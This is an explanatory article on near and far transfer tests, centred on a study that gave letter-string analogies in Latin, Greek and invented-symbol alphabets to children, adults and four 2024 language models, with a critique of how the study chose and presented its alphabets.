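# Near and far transfer tests of AI generalisation: choosing alphabets and symbol sets that a model has not seen in the same role

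## What are near and far transfer, and why do evaluators change the alphabet?

A transfer test checks whether a solver that can do a task in one setting can also do it in another. Psychologists have given such tests to people for more than a century, and researchers now also give them to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text in enormous collections of writing. A common version keeps the puzzle but replaces the alphabet. A solver that has learned the rule should be able to apply it to the new symbols, but one that relies on familiar examples may not.

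If a b changes to a c, what does g h change to? Most people answer g i, moving the second letter one place along the alphabet as in the example. Researchers call such puzzles letter-string analogies. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (preprint 2024, journal version 2026), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues gave this one to children, adults and language models in three alphabets.

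| Alphabet | Its order | Example | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | `a b c d e f g h i …` | `a b → a c` | `g h → ?` | `g i` |
| Greek | `α β γ δ ε ζ η θ …` | `α β → α γ` | `ζ η → ?` | `ζ θ` |
| Symbol list | `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :` | `* @ → * %` | `~ $ → ?` | `~ {` |

Every row uses the same rule, which replaces the last symbol with its successor. Schools don't teach that `{` comes after `$`, so in the bottom row the solver has to look up the order in the list the puzzle supplies. Any ordered list of this kind counts as an alphabet, even if nobody writes in it.

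### Near and far transfer

The psychology behind these tests goes back to 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. The participants learned the true area after each guess and improved. Thorndike and Woodworth then tested them on other shapes and sizes, and all but one improved more on shapes that resembled the practice ones. They concluded that practice at one task improves performance on another only where the two share identical elements. An element could be a remembered standard (this triangle is about as big as that rectangle) or a habit, such as adding a little to correct for guessing low.

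A change of alphabet leaves some elements identical, namely the layout of the question and the step to the next symbol, but the learner can no longer use the rote knowledge that i follows h. Thorndike and Woodworth also held that even a slight change in the material worsens performance, and that the loss grows as the material becomes less alike. On that view, any learner would normally do slightly worse in a new alphabet, so a small drop would not by itself show that the learner had no rule.

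Later psychologists distinguished near transfer from far transfer. Near transfer means applying what one knows in a setting that closely resembles the old one, as when a mechanic repairs a new but similar model of car. Far transfer means applying it in a setting that shares little with the original except abstract relations, as when a chess player uses a principle of strategy in politics. Stevenson and colleagues illustrate the difference with icebergs. A pyramid is like an iceberg in its visible shape, while consciousness is like an iceberg only in that most of it lies below the surface.

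A single measure of distance describes transfer poorly. Psychologists had argued for a hundred years about whether far transfer happens, and Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the deadlock on studies that differed in too many ways to compare. They set out nine dimensions along which transfer can vary. Three concern content: how specific the learned skill is, what change in performance counts as transfer, and how much the new task demands of memory. The other six concern context: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time that has passed, the purpose of the activity, the social setting, and the modality (such as writing or speech). Because transfer can vary in so many ways, Barnett and Ceci thought it misguided to estimate one overall effect size for far transfer.

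Under their scheme, changing the alphabet is a modest step. The child sees the symbol list shortly after the Latin letters, on the same tablet and in the same game. The field of knowledge changes somewhat, and the demands on memory arguably change too, since the child can recite the Latin order but has to search for a place in the symbol list. "Far" in an alphabet experiment therefore means farther than the Greek condition, but much nearer than transfer from chess to politics.

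### An older experiment with swapped letters

People took tests of this kind long before language models existed. In artificial grammar learning, an experimenter draws a diagram of points joined by arrows, puts a letter on each arrow, and produces strings by following the arrows from the entrance to an exit. Psychologists call such a diagram a finite-state grammar. One widely used grammar produces MSV, VXVS and MVRXSV but never MMVRX. Participants see strings but not the diagram.

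In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings from a grammar of this sort. Dienes and Altmann recount in *Transfer of implicit knowledge across domains* that the more strings people had studied, the more easily they memorised new ones. Their practice still helped when Reber kept the grammar but built the new strings from a different set of letters. Reber took this to mean that people had learned an abstract structure, which any set of symbols could fill.

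Later experimenters measured judgement instead of memorising. After the study phase, they told participants that the strings had followed rules, then showed them strings in other letters and asked which ones followed the same rules. Participants typically got 55 to 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing, and they did better when the letters stayed the same. Transfer also occurred between senses. In one experiment, people who had studied letter strings classified sequences of musical tones with 56% accuracy, against 49% for a control group.

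These effects are small, and Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, doubted that they showed what Reber thought. Few of the experiments had included people with no training. Where experimenters had tested untrained people, they sometimes scored 56 or 57%, as well as trained participants in a typical transfer study. The test strings themselves contain clues to the grammar. In the standard set, every string that obeys the grammar begins with M or V, so a string that begins with another letter looks out of place, and a person can learn to reject it during the test.

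Redington and Chater thought transfer was probably real, since a few well-controlled studies had found it, but they showed that it need not come from abstract rules. They wrote simple programs that stored only fragments of the training strings, pairs or triples of letters. Given a string in new letters, a program searched for a one-to-one translation into the old letters that left no unfamiliar fragment. For example, a program that had stored only the pairs VX and XV would accept BFBF by translating B as V and F as X. It would reject BFFB because no translation turns FF into a stored pair. On the materials from one of the better-controlled experiments, a program that stored triples and marked where strings began and ended was right 72% of the time, compared with 59% for the human participants. Programs that stored only pairs were right 50% of the time.

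On this account, the abstraction can take place during the test. The learner remembers fragments of the old strings and works out how the new letters correspond to the old ones. Success with new letters therefore shows that the learner mapped one set of symbols onto another at some point, but it doesn't show what the learner had stored before the test.

Much of the later dispute concerned repetition, a cue that remains after any one-to-one change of letters. VXSSV and BFDDB look alike even to someone who has never seen B, F or D in such a string, because each has a double letter in the same place. A participant who noticed only that no training string began with a doubled letter, and rejected every test string that did, would score 58% on the standard materials. In *The basis of transfer in artificial grammar learning*, Gómez, Gerken and Schvaneveldt (2000) trained people on grammars with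 and without repeated elements. Both groups learned much about which letters followed which, but only the group whose grammar contained repetitions could transfer anything to new letters. However, *Two modes of transfer in artificial grammar learning* reports an experiment in which transfer occurred even though rules of sequence were the only possible basis for it.

Letter-string analogies mix these two sorts of structure. When c d changes to c c e e, both letters double and the d also changes to its successor, e. A solver can see the doubling in any alphabet without knowing its order, but needs to know the order to find the successor. Doubling the right symbols in a new alphabet is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than also finding the right successor.

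### Why letter strings?

The puzzles come from the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In *The Copycat Project* (1984), he planned a program that would make analogies as people do and have some sense of their quality. To keep the problem manageable, he limited the program's world to strings of letters, which Mitchell, in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, describes as an idealised "microworld". For example, if abc changes to abd, what is the analogous change to ijk? Most people say ijl.

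Letter-string analogies are useful for comparing children with machines because they require little knowledge. A child who lacks the vocabulary can't solve a word analogy such as "body is to feet as table is to what?", and Stevenson and colleagues ruled out picture puzzles because the image-reading models of the time still had difficulty with children's versions. To solve a letter-string problem, one only has to tell the letters apart, notice when two are the same, and know their order. The order is the only substantial outside knowledge required, so an experimenter can replace it and print the new order at the top of the page.

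These puzzles can, however, have more than one reasonable answer. If abc changes to abd, then pqrs might become pqrt, but it might equally become pqrd, by the rule "replace the last letter with d". Evaluators score pqrt as correct because people tend to prefer it, so a solver that consistently applies the literal rule gets no credit. Many people also say that xyz becomes xya, but Mitchell and Hofstadter deliberately excluded that answer. In their alphabet z has no successor, so the solver has to interpret the string in some other way. Anyone who invents an alphabet must likewise decide what, if anything, comes before its first symbol and after its last.

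### What a language model has already met

A language model receives and produces text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary, rather than letter by letter. A token may be a single character, part of a word or a whole word. Software splits the input into tokens, and the model represents each one by a list of numbers, its embedding, and computes which token is likely to come next. Spaces affect how the text is split. In "a b c" each letter will probably get its own token, while "abc" may well be a single token, in which case the model does not receive the letters separately.

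Most alphabet tests are zero-shot, meaning the model receives instructions and a problem but no training on the task and no series of solved examples. Researchers use the term a little loosely. Stevenson and colleagues, for example, call their set-up zero-shot, although their instructions included one easy solved example, in which a changes to b and j changes to k.

A zero-shot test gives no examples in the prompt, but the model may still have seen examples in its training data. A model trained on much of the internet has seen the Latin alphabet in order many times. It has very likely seen letter-string analogies too, because researchers have been publishing them, often with the answers, since the 1980s. An experimenter can ask a teacher whether a class of eight-year-olds has studied Greek, but a language model's prior exposure is harder to check because its training data runs to trillions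 of tokens and developers seldom publish it.

This became a practical problem in 2023, when Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, matched or beat college students on several kinds of analogy, including letter strings. The result left open whether the model was reasoning or had already processed similar problems in its training data. To test this, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the order of some letters in the Latin alphabet or replaced letters with other symbols, so that the problems called for the same reasoning but were unlikely to resemble the training data. They argued that a solver with a robust procedure should do about as well on the rewritten problems as on the originals, while one that depends on resemblance should do much worse. They could not confirm that the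 rewritten problems were unlike the training data, because they had no way to inspect it.

### The two requirements

For the test to work, the solver must not have already seen the replacement alphabet's symbols in the same role, as members of this ordered list, but must still be able to process them. A person needs to be able to tell the symbols apart, and a language model needs to be able to read them and write them back.

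Stevenson and colleagues chose their symbol list because, they reasoned, neither the people nor the models had seen it before "in this context", yet children could tell the symbols apart and, for the models, they were ordinary keyboard characters. The qualification "in this context" matters because any model has seen `$` in front of prices and `{` at the start of a block of computer code, but presumably not an alphabet in which `$` comes eighth and `{` ninth.

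For a language model, the two requirements conflict because both depend on how often a symbol occurs in the training text. A common symbol is easy to read and write, but it has had more chances to appear in the role that the test needs to be new, and the model carries over associations from its other uses. A rare symbol is more likely to be new in that role, but the model has had less text from which to learn how to handle it, and the software may split it into several tokens. A wrong answer could then reflect trouble with the symbol rather than with the rule. People mostly avoid this problem. A child can immediately tell apart a dozen freshly drawn squiggles, whereas a model that works on text cannot receive a shape that has no character code.

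The Greek condition met one requirement at the expense of the other. People saw the actual letters, while the models were given the letters' names (alpha, beta and so on) because they could list the Greek alphabet in that form when asked. That ability is good evidence both that the models could process the names and that they had already learned them as an ordered alphabet, which the children had not.

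A shuffled Latin alphabet is a different compromise because it puts familiar letters in an unfamiliar order. One of Lewis and Mitchell's alphabets exchanges b and u, so that the successor of a is u. Every model can read and write these letters, and the new order is probably absent from its training text, but the model has also learned the usual order, which can interfere with the new one.

It is easier to test whether a model can process an alphabet than whether the alphabet is new to it. Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension by asking the models for the successor or predecessor of a symbol in the stated alphabet, avoiding the two ends of the list. Evaluators cannot test novelty by asking the model, because it may have seen an alphabet in training and still be unable to report that it did.

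## What happened when people and models solved the same puzzles in Latin, Greek and invented alphabets?

Stevenson and colleagues were the first to give letter-string analogies to children. They tested children alongside adults because children are still developing the ability to reason by analogy. They expected the models to do as well as adults on the Latin puzzles, and both to do better than children. They suspected that a new alphabet would make the models do worse but would not affect the people.

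### The people and the models

The researchers recruited 44 children aged 7 to 9 from a Montessori school in the Netherlands that doesn't use tablets or computers with that age group. The children did the puzzles on a tablet, and because their reading was still limited, they were first given spoken instructions. Two did not finish, which left 42. The adults came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They were 24 years old on average and had at least completed secondary school. The researchers dropped six of the 68 adults for not answering more than 80% of the questions, a threshold set in advance.

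The main comparison used four language models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemma-2 27B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. (27B and 405B mean 27 and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.) Stevenson and colleagues tested more models, but the main results in their 2025 preprint include only the strongest from each company. They mention that models from Mistral and Qwen did far worse.

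To compare a single model with a group of people, the researchers gave each model the whole test about 55 times. They varied the puzzles slightly by shifting every letter along the alphabet, so that "a b changes to a c, what does l m change to?" became "b c changes to b d, what does m n change to?"

Fifty-five runs of GPT-4o are closer to one person taking 55 versions of a test than to 55 people taking it. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most probable token at each step, so it gives nearly the same answer whenever it receives the same text. The runs differed only in which variants they contained and in the conversation preceding each puzzle. With 15 puzzles and four shifted variants of each, a model was given at most 75 distinct questions but produced over 800 answers. The models' small error bars therefore show how steady a score is across these variants,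 but give little information about how it would change with a different symbol list.

### The five puzzles

Each alphabet had the same five items, built from rules that the researchers expected children to know.

| Item | What the solver has to do | Latin | Symbol list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace the last symbol with its successor | `a b → a c`, so `g h → g i` | `* @ → * %`, so `~ $ → ~ {` |
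| 2 | Replace the last symbol with its successor and double both symbols | `c d → c c e e`, so `m n → m m o o` | `% ! → % % ^ ^`, so `= : → = = ) )` |
| 3 | Move the last symbol on by two places | `e f → e h`, so `k l → k n` | `@ % → @ ^`, so `# ~ → # {` |
| 4 | Replace the last symbol with its successor and double it | `d e → d f f`, so `g h → g i i` | `! ^ → ! # #`, so `$ { → $ = =` |
| 5 | Replace the first symbol with its predecessor, in a string where every symbol is doubled | `c d → b d`, so `m m n n → l l n n` | `^ # → ! #`, so `= = : : → { { : :` |

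In item 3, the first character stays the same and the second moves forward two places. In Latin, `e f` becomes `e h`, so `k l` becomes `k n`. In Greek, `ε ζ` becomes `ε θ`, so `ι κ` becomes `ι μ`. The symbol list begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`, and `@ %` becomes `@ ^`, so `# ~` becomes `# {`. Most adults can do the Latin version from memory, but in the symbol version everyone has to find `%` and `^` in the list, count the distance between them, then find `~` and count again.

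The Latin alphabet was the baseline. Stevenson and colleagues chose Greek for near transfer because its letters look somewhat like Latin ones but were otherwise unfamiliar to the children. The models, however, received the letters' names instead of the letters themselves. For far transfer, the researchers used a list of symbols that they assumed would be new to everyone as an alphabet. Each puzzle uses the same rule in every alphabet, so a difference in scores should come from the alphabet rather than the difficulty of the rule.

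However, each condition uses only one alphabet, so a low score on the symbol list could come from the distance of the transfer or from something particular to these twelve marks in this order. The shifted variants don't help separate the two explanations, because they move a puzzle along the list without changing the list. When the researchers reordered the symbols by Unicode number, the code by which computers identify each character, two of the four models improved.

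The list as printed also contradicts three of the five answers. It runs `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`, but the answers to items 4 and 5 require `=` to come directly after `{`, and the answer to item 2 requires a closing bracket after the colon. All five items work if the list is `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { = : )`. The printed list is probably a misprint, because adults could hardly have averaged 89% on the symbol puzzles if the list on their screens had contradicted three of the five expected answers. The published prompt has only a placeholder where the list belongs, so anyone reusing the items should check the list in the researchers' public code.

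### How people and models received them

The people first solved two practice puzzles without being told whether they were right. In one, a changes to b and j changes to k. In the other, c d changes to c d d and j k changes to j k k. Adults, who had no researcher in the room, also saw a simple example with feedback. Everyone then did the five Latin, five Greek and five symbol items, and saw the relevant alphabet before each set.

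Each model received a general instruction that listed the alphabet and included one solved example, which was the first practice puzzle. The children never saw the answer to that puzzle, so the models had a slight advantage, and this difference can't explain why the models fell behind. Before every puzzle, the researchers listed the alphabet again. They worded the question as "If [A] changes to [B], what does [C] change to?", which worked best overall of the five wordings they had tried.

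A difference in wording may have favoured the children. The researchers told the children that the Greek letters and the symbols were "secret code" letters, but told the models only "the symbol list is", followed by the list. Describing the marks as letters in a secret code gives a child a strong hint to treat them as an alphabet, and Stevenson and colleagues later concluded that the models had failed to carry over this idea.

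The researchers limited each model's answer to 10 tokens, and the preprint by Stevenson and colleagues reports a further instruction, "Only give the answer, no other words or text." The longest answers have four symbols, so the models had no room to write out any working, such as numbering the list and counting along it. Children also gave only an answer, but they could first look back and forth along the list as often as they liked. The study therefore measures what the models of 2024 could do without writing out their working.

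Everyone also saw the three alphabets in the same order, with the same five rules in the same sequence. A child had already solved a Latin and a Greek puzzle with the same rule before reaching the first symbol puzzle. If practice raised the later scores, it could have hidden a real drop in performance from switching to symbols. Giving some participants the symbols first would have separated the two effects, but nobody started with them.

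The researchers put the whole earlier conversation, including the model's own answers, before each new puzzle so that the models, too, could benefit from practice. A model could then detect when a rule recurred, but it could also repeat an earlier mistake because the conversation didn't mark answers as right or wrong.

### The scores

The table gives the average proportion of correct answers.

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbol list | Change from Latin to symbols |
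|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Children | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.27 | −0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 | −0.46 |

In Latin, adults, GPT-4o and Llama all did significantly better than the children, while Claude and Gemma did about as well as the children. On the symbol list, every model did worse than the children. GPT-4o led the children by 23 points in Latin but trailed them by 19 on symbols, so something about the new alphabet must have hurt its performance much more than theirs. If it had trailed them in all three alphabets, the explanation could simply have been that it was worse at analogies.

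For each group, Stevenson and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the three averages with those expected by chance. The resulting F value stays near or below 1 when the alphabet makes no difference. F was 0.95 for adults and 0.27 for children, but for the models it ranged from 29.5 (Claude) to 135 (Llama), far beyond what chance would explain. In follow-up tests, every model did significantly worse in Greek than in Latin, and significantly worse again with symbols (p = 0.012 for Llama's drop from Latin to Greek, p < 0.001 for all other drops).

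With about 40 children, the average scores have standard errors of 3 to 5 percentage points, so a small change could have gone undetected, though one as large as GPT-4o's very probably would have shown up. The children's scores varied more on symbols than on Latin (standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.22), and so did the adults'. Some people may have found the symbols harder and others easier, with little effect on the average.

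The evidence for a drop from Latin to Greek is weaker than the evidence for a drop from Latin to symbols. In a smaller follow-up, Stevenson and colleagues ran the models with and without the earlier conversation. Without it, Llama scored 0.67 in both Latin and Greek, which contradicts their statement that its scores still fell in both new alphabets. Claude scored higher in Greek (0.75) than in Latin (0.65), although differences of this size could be chance in so small a sample. All four models still scored lower on symbols than in Latin.

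In the same follow-up, practice did not help every model. Without the earlier puzzles in the conversation, Claude's symbol score fell from 0.40 to 0.20, but Llama's rose from 0.20 to 0.43 and Gemma's from 0.04 to 0.20. The earlier puzzles seem to have lowered Llama's and Gemma's scores, perhaps because the models repeated their own mistakes or kept using the previous alphabet. The way the researchers presented the puzzles may therefore explain part of Llama's sharp drop in the main experiment.

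### Which puzzles were hardest

Averaged over the three alphabets, the proportions correct on each item were as follows.

| Group | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Children | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
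| Gemma-2 27B | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Every group did best on item 1 and worst on item 5. The children and GPT-4o scored within 7 points of each other on every item. Both had trouble with the same rules, even though a new alphabet affected them very differently.

Stevenson and colleagues blame the predecessor rule for the low scores on item 5. They rule out doubling because item 2 also involves it, yet most groups solved that item much more often. But the two items use doubling in different ways. In item 2 the example shows the doubling and the solver copies it. In item 5 the example has single letters (c d changes to b d) while the question has doubled ones (m m n n), so the solver has to see each pair as a unit and change both letters of the first pair. A child who understood predecessors could still get stuck there. The researchers later tested the rules one at a time, which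 is a better way to find out which one causes the difficulty.

### What the wrong answers looked like

The researchers sorted the errors by computer. If a b changes to a c c, the expected answer for g h is g i i. A solver who answers g c c has followed a literal rule, "replace the last letter with c c". One who answers g h h has doubled the last letter without changing it to its successor, and one who answers g i has used the successor without doubling it. Other categories covered answers that used a wrong rule, such as successor instead of predecessor, and answers that copied a string from the puzzle. The rest went under "other".

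| Group | Literal | Only one change | Wrong rule or copied | Other | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0% | 2% | 0% | 9% | 89% |
| Children | 0% | 6% | 1% | 23% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 7% | 2% | 12% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 8% | 10% | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 | 5% | 19% | 9% | 9% | 58% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 21% | 12% | 7% | 22% | 38% |

Another 5% of the children's answers were blank. At least some of these were probably accidental, because two children had submitted empty answers by mistake during practice. So the children's true ability may be slightly higher than their score.

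Literal answers are the most awkward category because, as Stevenson and colleagues acknowledge, they are not really mistakes. People in this study gave almost none. If literal answers counted as correct, GPT-4o's overall score would rise from 65% to 78% and Llama's from 60% to 68%, and both models would overtake the children, who would stay at 66%.

Literal answers could explain the whole drop on symbols for GPT-4o and Gemma, but only part of it for Llama and Claude. These are upper limits, because the published figures don't break literal answers down by alphabet and the calculation assumes that all of them occurred in the symbol set. Literal answers made up 13% of GPT-4o's answers across three equally long sets, so they could make up at most 39% of its answers on symbols, enough to account for its drop of 37 points. They could explain at most 24 of Llama's 52 points and 15 of Claude's 22.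 The real shares are presumably lower, but a model might switch to the literal rule on symbols precisely because that rule requires no knowledge of the order. An evaluator can't tell from a literal answer whether the model preferred that reading or couldn't find the successor.

The researchers also measured how far each wrong answer was from the expected one by counting the edits (characters inserted, deleted or replaced) needed to turn one into the other. The models' wrong answers were on average just under two edits away. In one item, c d changed to b d, and the expected answer for m m n n was l l n n. Six runs of GPT-4o answered l m m n to that item or a variant of it. Three children answered m m, which is six edits away from the expected answer.

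Children's errors were farther from the correct answers in all three alphabets, and Stevenson and colleagues suggest that some children had given up on analogy and were doing something else. But the measure exaggerates the difference because it counts spaces. A missing letter counts as two edits, one for the letter and one for its space, while a wrong letter counts as one. The edit count may therefore understate how close the child who wrote m m was to understanding the puzzle.

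### Larger models and later ones

Within each company's range, larger models generally did better, especially on symbols, but size alone doesn't explain the differences in scores. Llama-3.1 405B has fifteen times as many parameters as Gemma-2 27B and scored about twice as high on symbols, but it was still well behind Claude and GPT-4o. The OpenAI comparison, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, also mixes the effect of size with that of several years of other improvements in training.

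Stevenson and colleagues concluded that the models they tested could not generalise as children can. They thought the models lacked a flexible concept of an alphabet as an ordered sequence that could be made of any symbols. People can read a new list and use it straight away. The models, they argue, seem to need an alphabet that training has already built into their parameters, and could not construct a usable one from the list in the prompt. In the preprint they had written that performance on symbols "deteriorates almost entirely". They changed this to "deteriorates greatly" in the published version, which better fits GPT-4o's result of 48%.

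They go further and agree with earlier researchers that robust analogical transfer is uniquely human, and ask whether it separates human from artificial general intelligence. The experiment gives much weaker support to this claim. It shows that four models did badly with one invented list when answering immediately, but it can't show that no AI system could do well.

A University of Amsterdam press release, *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025), made the result sound broader still by reporting that children scored 67% and "AI only 34%". The 34% is the average of four symbol scores that range from 14% to 48%. It excludes the Latin puzzles, where the models averaged 73% and the children 62%. The release also described the four models as "today's leading AI models", although newer ones had replaced them by December 2025.

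Newer models have done far better on a related test. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five of them puzzles in a shuffled Latin alphabet. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length before answering, solved 99% of the puzzles that used neighbouring letters, while the weakest model solved 59%.

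## Is the Greek alphabet near and the symbol list far, and for whom?

Stevenson and colleagues treat Greek as near transfer and the symbol list as far transfer, which puts the three alphabets on a single scale of distance from Latin. But an alphabet can be unfamiliar in its symbols, order or role without being unfamiliar in all three. Familiarity also depends on the solver, so the same alphabet can be new to a child but common in a language model's training data.

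### Symbol, order and role

A symbol is unfamiliar if the solver has trouble recognising or reproducing it. A child who has never seen `ξ` has to learn to tell it apart from `ζ`. A model needs to have seen the token often enough to recognise and reproduce it.

An order is unfamiliar if the solver doesn't already know which item follows which. Webb et al. (2025) point out that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to convert each letter into its place in the list, which requires accurate counting. The solver has to do the same work whether the list contains letters or punctuation marks.

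A symbol's role is unfamiliar if the solver knows the symbol but has never used it that way, as when `$` serves as a letter of an alphabet.

The table applies these distinctions to four alphabets, including shuffled Latin. It lists Greek twice for models because an experimenter can supply either the letters or their names.

| Alphabet | Solver | Symbols | Order | Role as an alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
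| Latin | Child or model | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar |
| Greek letters (`α β γ`) | Child | New, though some look Latin | New | New |
| Greek letters (`α β γ`) | Model | Familiar but less common | Familiar | Familiar |
| Greek names (alpha, beta, gamma) | Model | Familiar, but words instead of letters | Familiar | Familiar |
| Shuffled Latin | Child or model | Familiar | New, and in conflict with the usual order | Familiar |
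| Symbol list | Child | Partly familiar | New | New |
| Symbol list | Model | Familiar | New | New |

It isn't obvious whether Greek or shuffled Latin is nearer for a model. Shuffled Latin's symbols are more common, but the model already knows the order of the Greek alphabet. The answer depends on whether a new symbol or a new order causes the model more trouble, and an experimenter can't assume that if the experiment is meant to find it out.

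For a child, Greek and the symbol list are similar, since both have a new order and a new role. The symbols in the list may even be more familiar than the Greek letters, since an eight-year-old has probably used `!`, `?` and `=` at school, but not `ξ`. The symbol list as printed is also half as long as the Greek alphabet (12 symbols against 24), so a child has less to search.

The children scored almost the same in Greek (66%) and with symbols (67%). This might mean that distance doesn't matter to children, or that the two alphabets were about equally far for them. Either way, the children transferred the rules, because they had to work from an order they had not learned. The evidence that they handle near and far transfer equally well is weaker, because the experiment may not have tested them at two different distances.

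### Greek letters for people and Greek names for models

Stevenson and colleagues chose Greek with the children in mind, and their reasons don't apply to the models. A child who could recite the Greek letter names in order would have been a poor participant for this condition, but the models were given those names because they could recite them.

The Greek names also remove the visual resemblance that was supposed to make Greek near. A child going from Latin to Greek sees one set of letters replaced by another, while a model receives words in place of single letters. In that respect the symbol list is closer to Latin than the Greek names are, because it also consists of single characters separated by spaces.

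Writing Greek letters as names may cause a further problem. The answer to the second Greek puzzle is "kappa kappa mu mu", and some of the shifted variants need longer names, such as omicron. If the tokenizer splits each name into two or three tokens, a four-name answer comes close to the researchers' limit of 10 tokens. A model that ran out of tokens would get the puzzle wrong for a reason unrelated to analogy. The answers in Latin letters and in symbols are short enough to avoid this.

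On the other hand, Greek offered the models a shortcut. The Greek and Latin alphabets are related, and parts of their order still match. For example, kappa, lambda, mu and nu come in the same order as k, l, m and n. Four of the five Greek questions in the original set need only a step within that sequence.

| Item | Greek question and answer | Same step in Latin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ζ η → ζ θ` | No match |
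| 2 | `κ λ → κ κ μ μ` | `k l → k k m m` |
| 3 | `ι κ → ι μ` | `i k → i m` |
| 4 | `λ μ → λ ν ν` | `l m → l n n` |
| 5 | `ν ν ξ ξ → μ μ ξ ξ` | n is replaced by m |

A solver that understood the rule could therefore have taken the first letter of each name and used the Latin order. The models saw the names, but children saw only the Greek shapes, where `ν` looks like a v and `λ` doesn't look much like an l, so the shortcut was of little use to them. The shortcut fails on some of the models' questions, because some shifted variants require a step to or from xi, where the Greek and Latin orders no longer match.

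The models had learned the order of the Greek alphabet and sometimes had a shortcut, but they still did worse in Greek than in Latin. Not having learned the alphabet therefore can't explain the drop. They may have learned the Greek order less thoroughly, because their training data presumably included far more text that depends on Latin order. A person who can recite an alphabet from the beginning may likewise hesitate when asked what comes two places after kappa. Stevenson and colleagues expected small differences in difficulty even between shifted versions of one puzzle, because a model's accuracy depends on how often particular tokens occur in its training data.

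The adults' familiarity with the Greek alphabet falls between the children's and the models'. They had all finished secondary school, so most will have met `α`, `β` and `π` in mathematics as names for angles and constants. The symbols were therefore partly familiar, but usually in another role, and a few adults may have known the whole order of the alphabet.

In the University of Amsterdam press release, Claire Stevenson says that letter sequences give "a level playing field" because they require hardly any specialised knowledge. That is reasonable for the Latin puzzles and roughly so for the symbols. But the Greek puzzles depended on the order of the alphabet, which the models had learned and the children had not.

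Two small changes to the Greek condition would show which part of it caused the models' difficulty. One would replace the names of the Greek letters with the letters themselves, in the same known order. The other would keep the names but shuffle them.

### Which alphabet was harder depended on the model

The larger drop came at different steps for different models, which suggests that near and far are not properties of the alphabets alone. In the main experiment, Llama lost 5 points between Latin and Greek and another 47 between Greek and symbols, so the labels fit Llama well. GPT-4o lost 22 points between Latin and Greek, the supposedly near step, and only 15 between Greek and symbols.

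In some of the smaller tests, the symbol list was easier than Greek. When Stevenson and colleagues gave GPT-4o the puzzles without the earlier conversation, it scored 0.57 on symbols and 0.43 in Greek. There were so few puzzles that this gap could easily be chance. They also asked the models to name the symbol one or two places before or after a given one, with no analogy to solve. Gemma did worse at this in Greek than in the symbol list.

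These reversals are too small or too few to show that Greek is farther than the symbol list for any model. But they are consistent with the table above, in which Greek names and the symbol list differ from Latin in different ways, because a model can handle some of these differences better than others.

### What happened when the symbols were sorted

The clearest evidence that distance depends on the solver comes from a test in an appendix. The Latin and Greek letters run in order of their Unicode numbers, but the symbol list does not. Its first four characters, `* @ % !`, have the numbers 42, 64, 37 and 33. Stevenson and colleagues wondered whether this had made the symbols harder, so they sorted the list by Unicode number and ran the models again. The twelve printed symbols would then read `! # $ % * : = ? @ ^ { ~`.

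| Model | Latin | Greek | Symbols, original order | Symbols, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Sorting raised Claude's and Gemma's scores by 32 points each. It made no difference to GPT-4o and little to Llama. Averaged over the four models, it closed more than half of the gap between symbols and Greek.

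In the main text of their 2025 preprint, Stevenson and colleagues wrote that sorting had not improved the models' performance, although the appendix contained these figures. In the published version, they acknowledge some improvement for Claude and Gemma but maintain that their main finding held, since performance fell from the Latin alphabet to the other two.

That is true of the averages, and every model scored lower on the sorted symbols than in Latin. But the main experiment had found two drops, from Latin to Greek and then from Greek to symbols. With the sorted list, Claude and GPT-4o did exactly as well on symbols as in Greek, as GPT-4o had with the original order. Claude's gap between Latin and symbols was 12 points, or three answers, which could easily be due to chance. The far alphabet was therefore harder than the near one for Gemma and Llama in this test, and only Llama's gap was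 large.

According to Stevenson and colleagues, each of these scores is based on only 25 answers, from five puzzles in five different wordings. Claude went from 10 right answers to 18, Gemma from 1 to 9, and Llama from 5 to 7. Changes as large as Claude's and Gemma's would be unlikely by chance if the 25 answers were independent, but five wordings of one puzzle are closely related. If a model begins to solve one more puzzle in all five wordings, its score rises by 20 percentage points.

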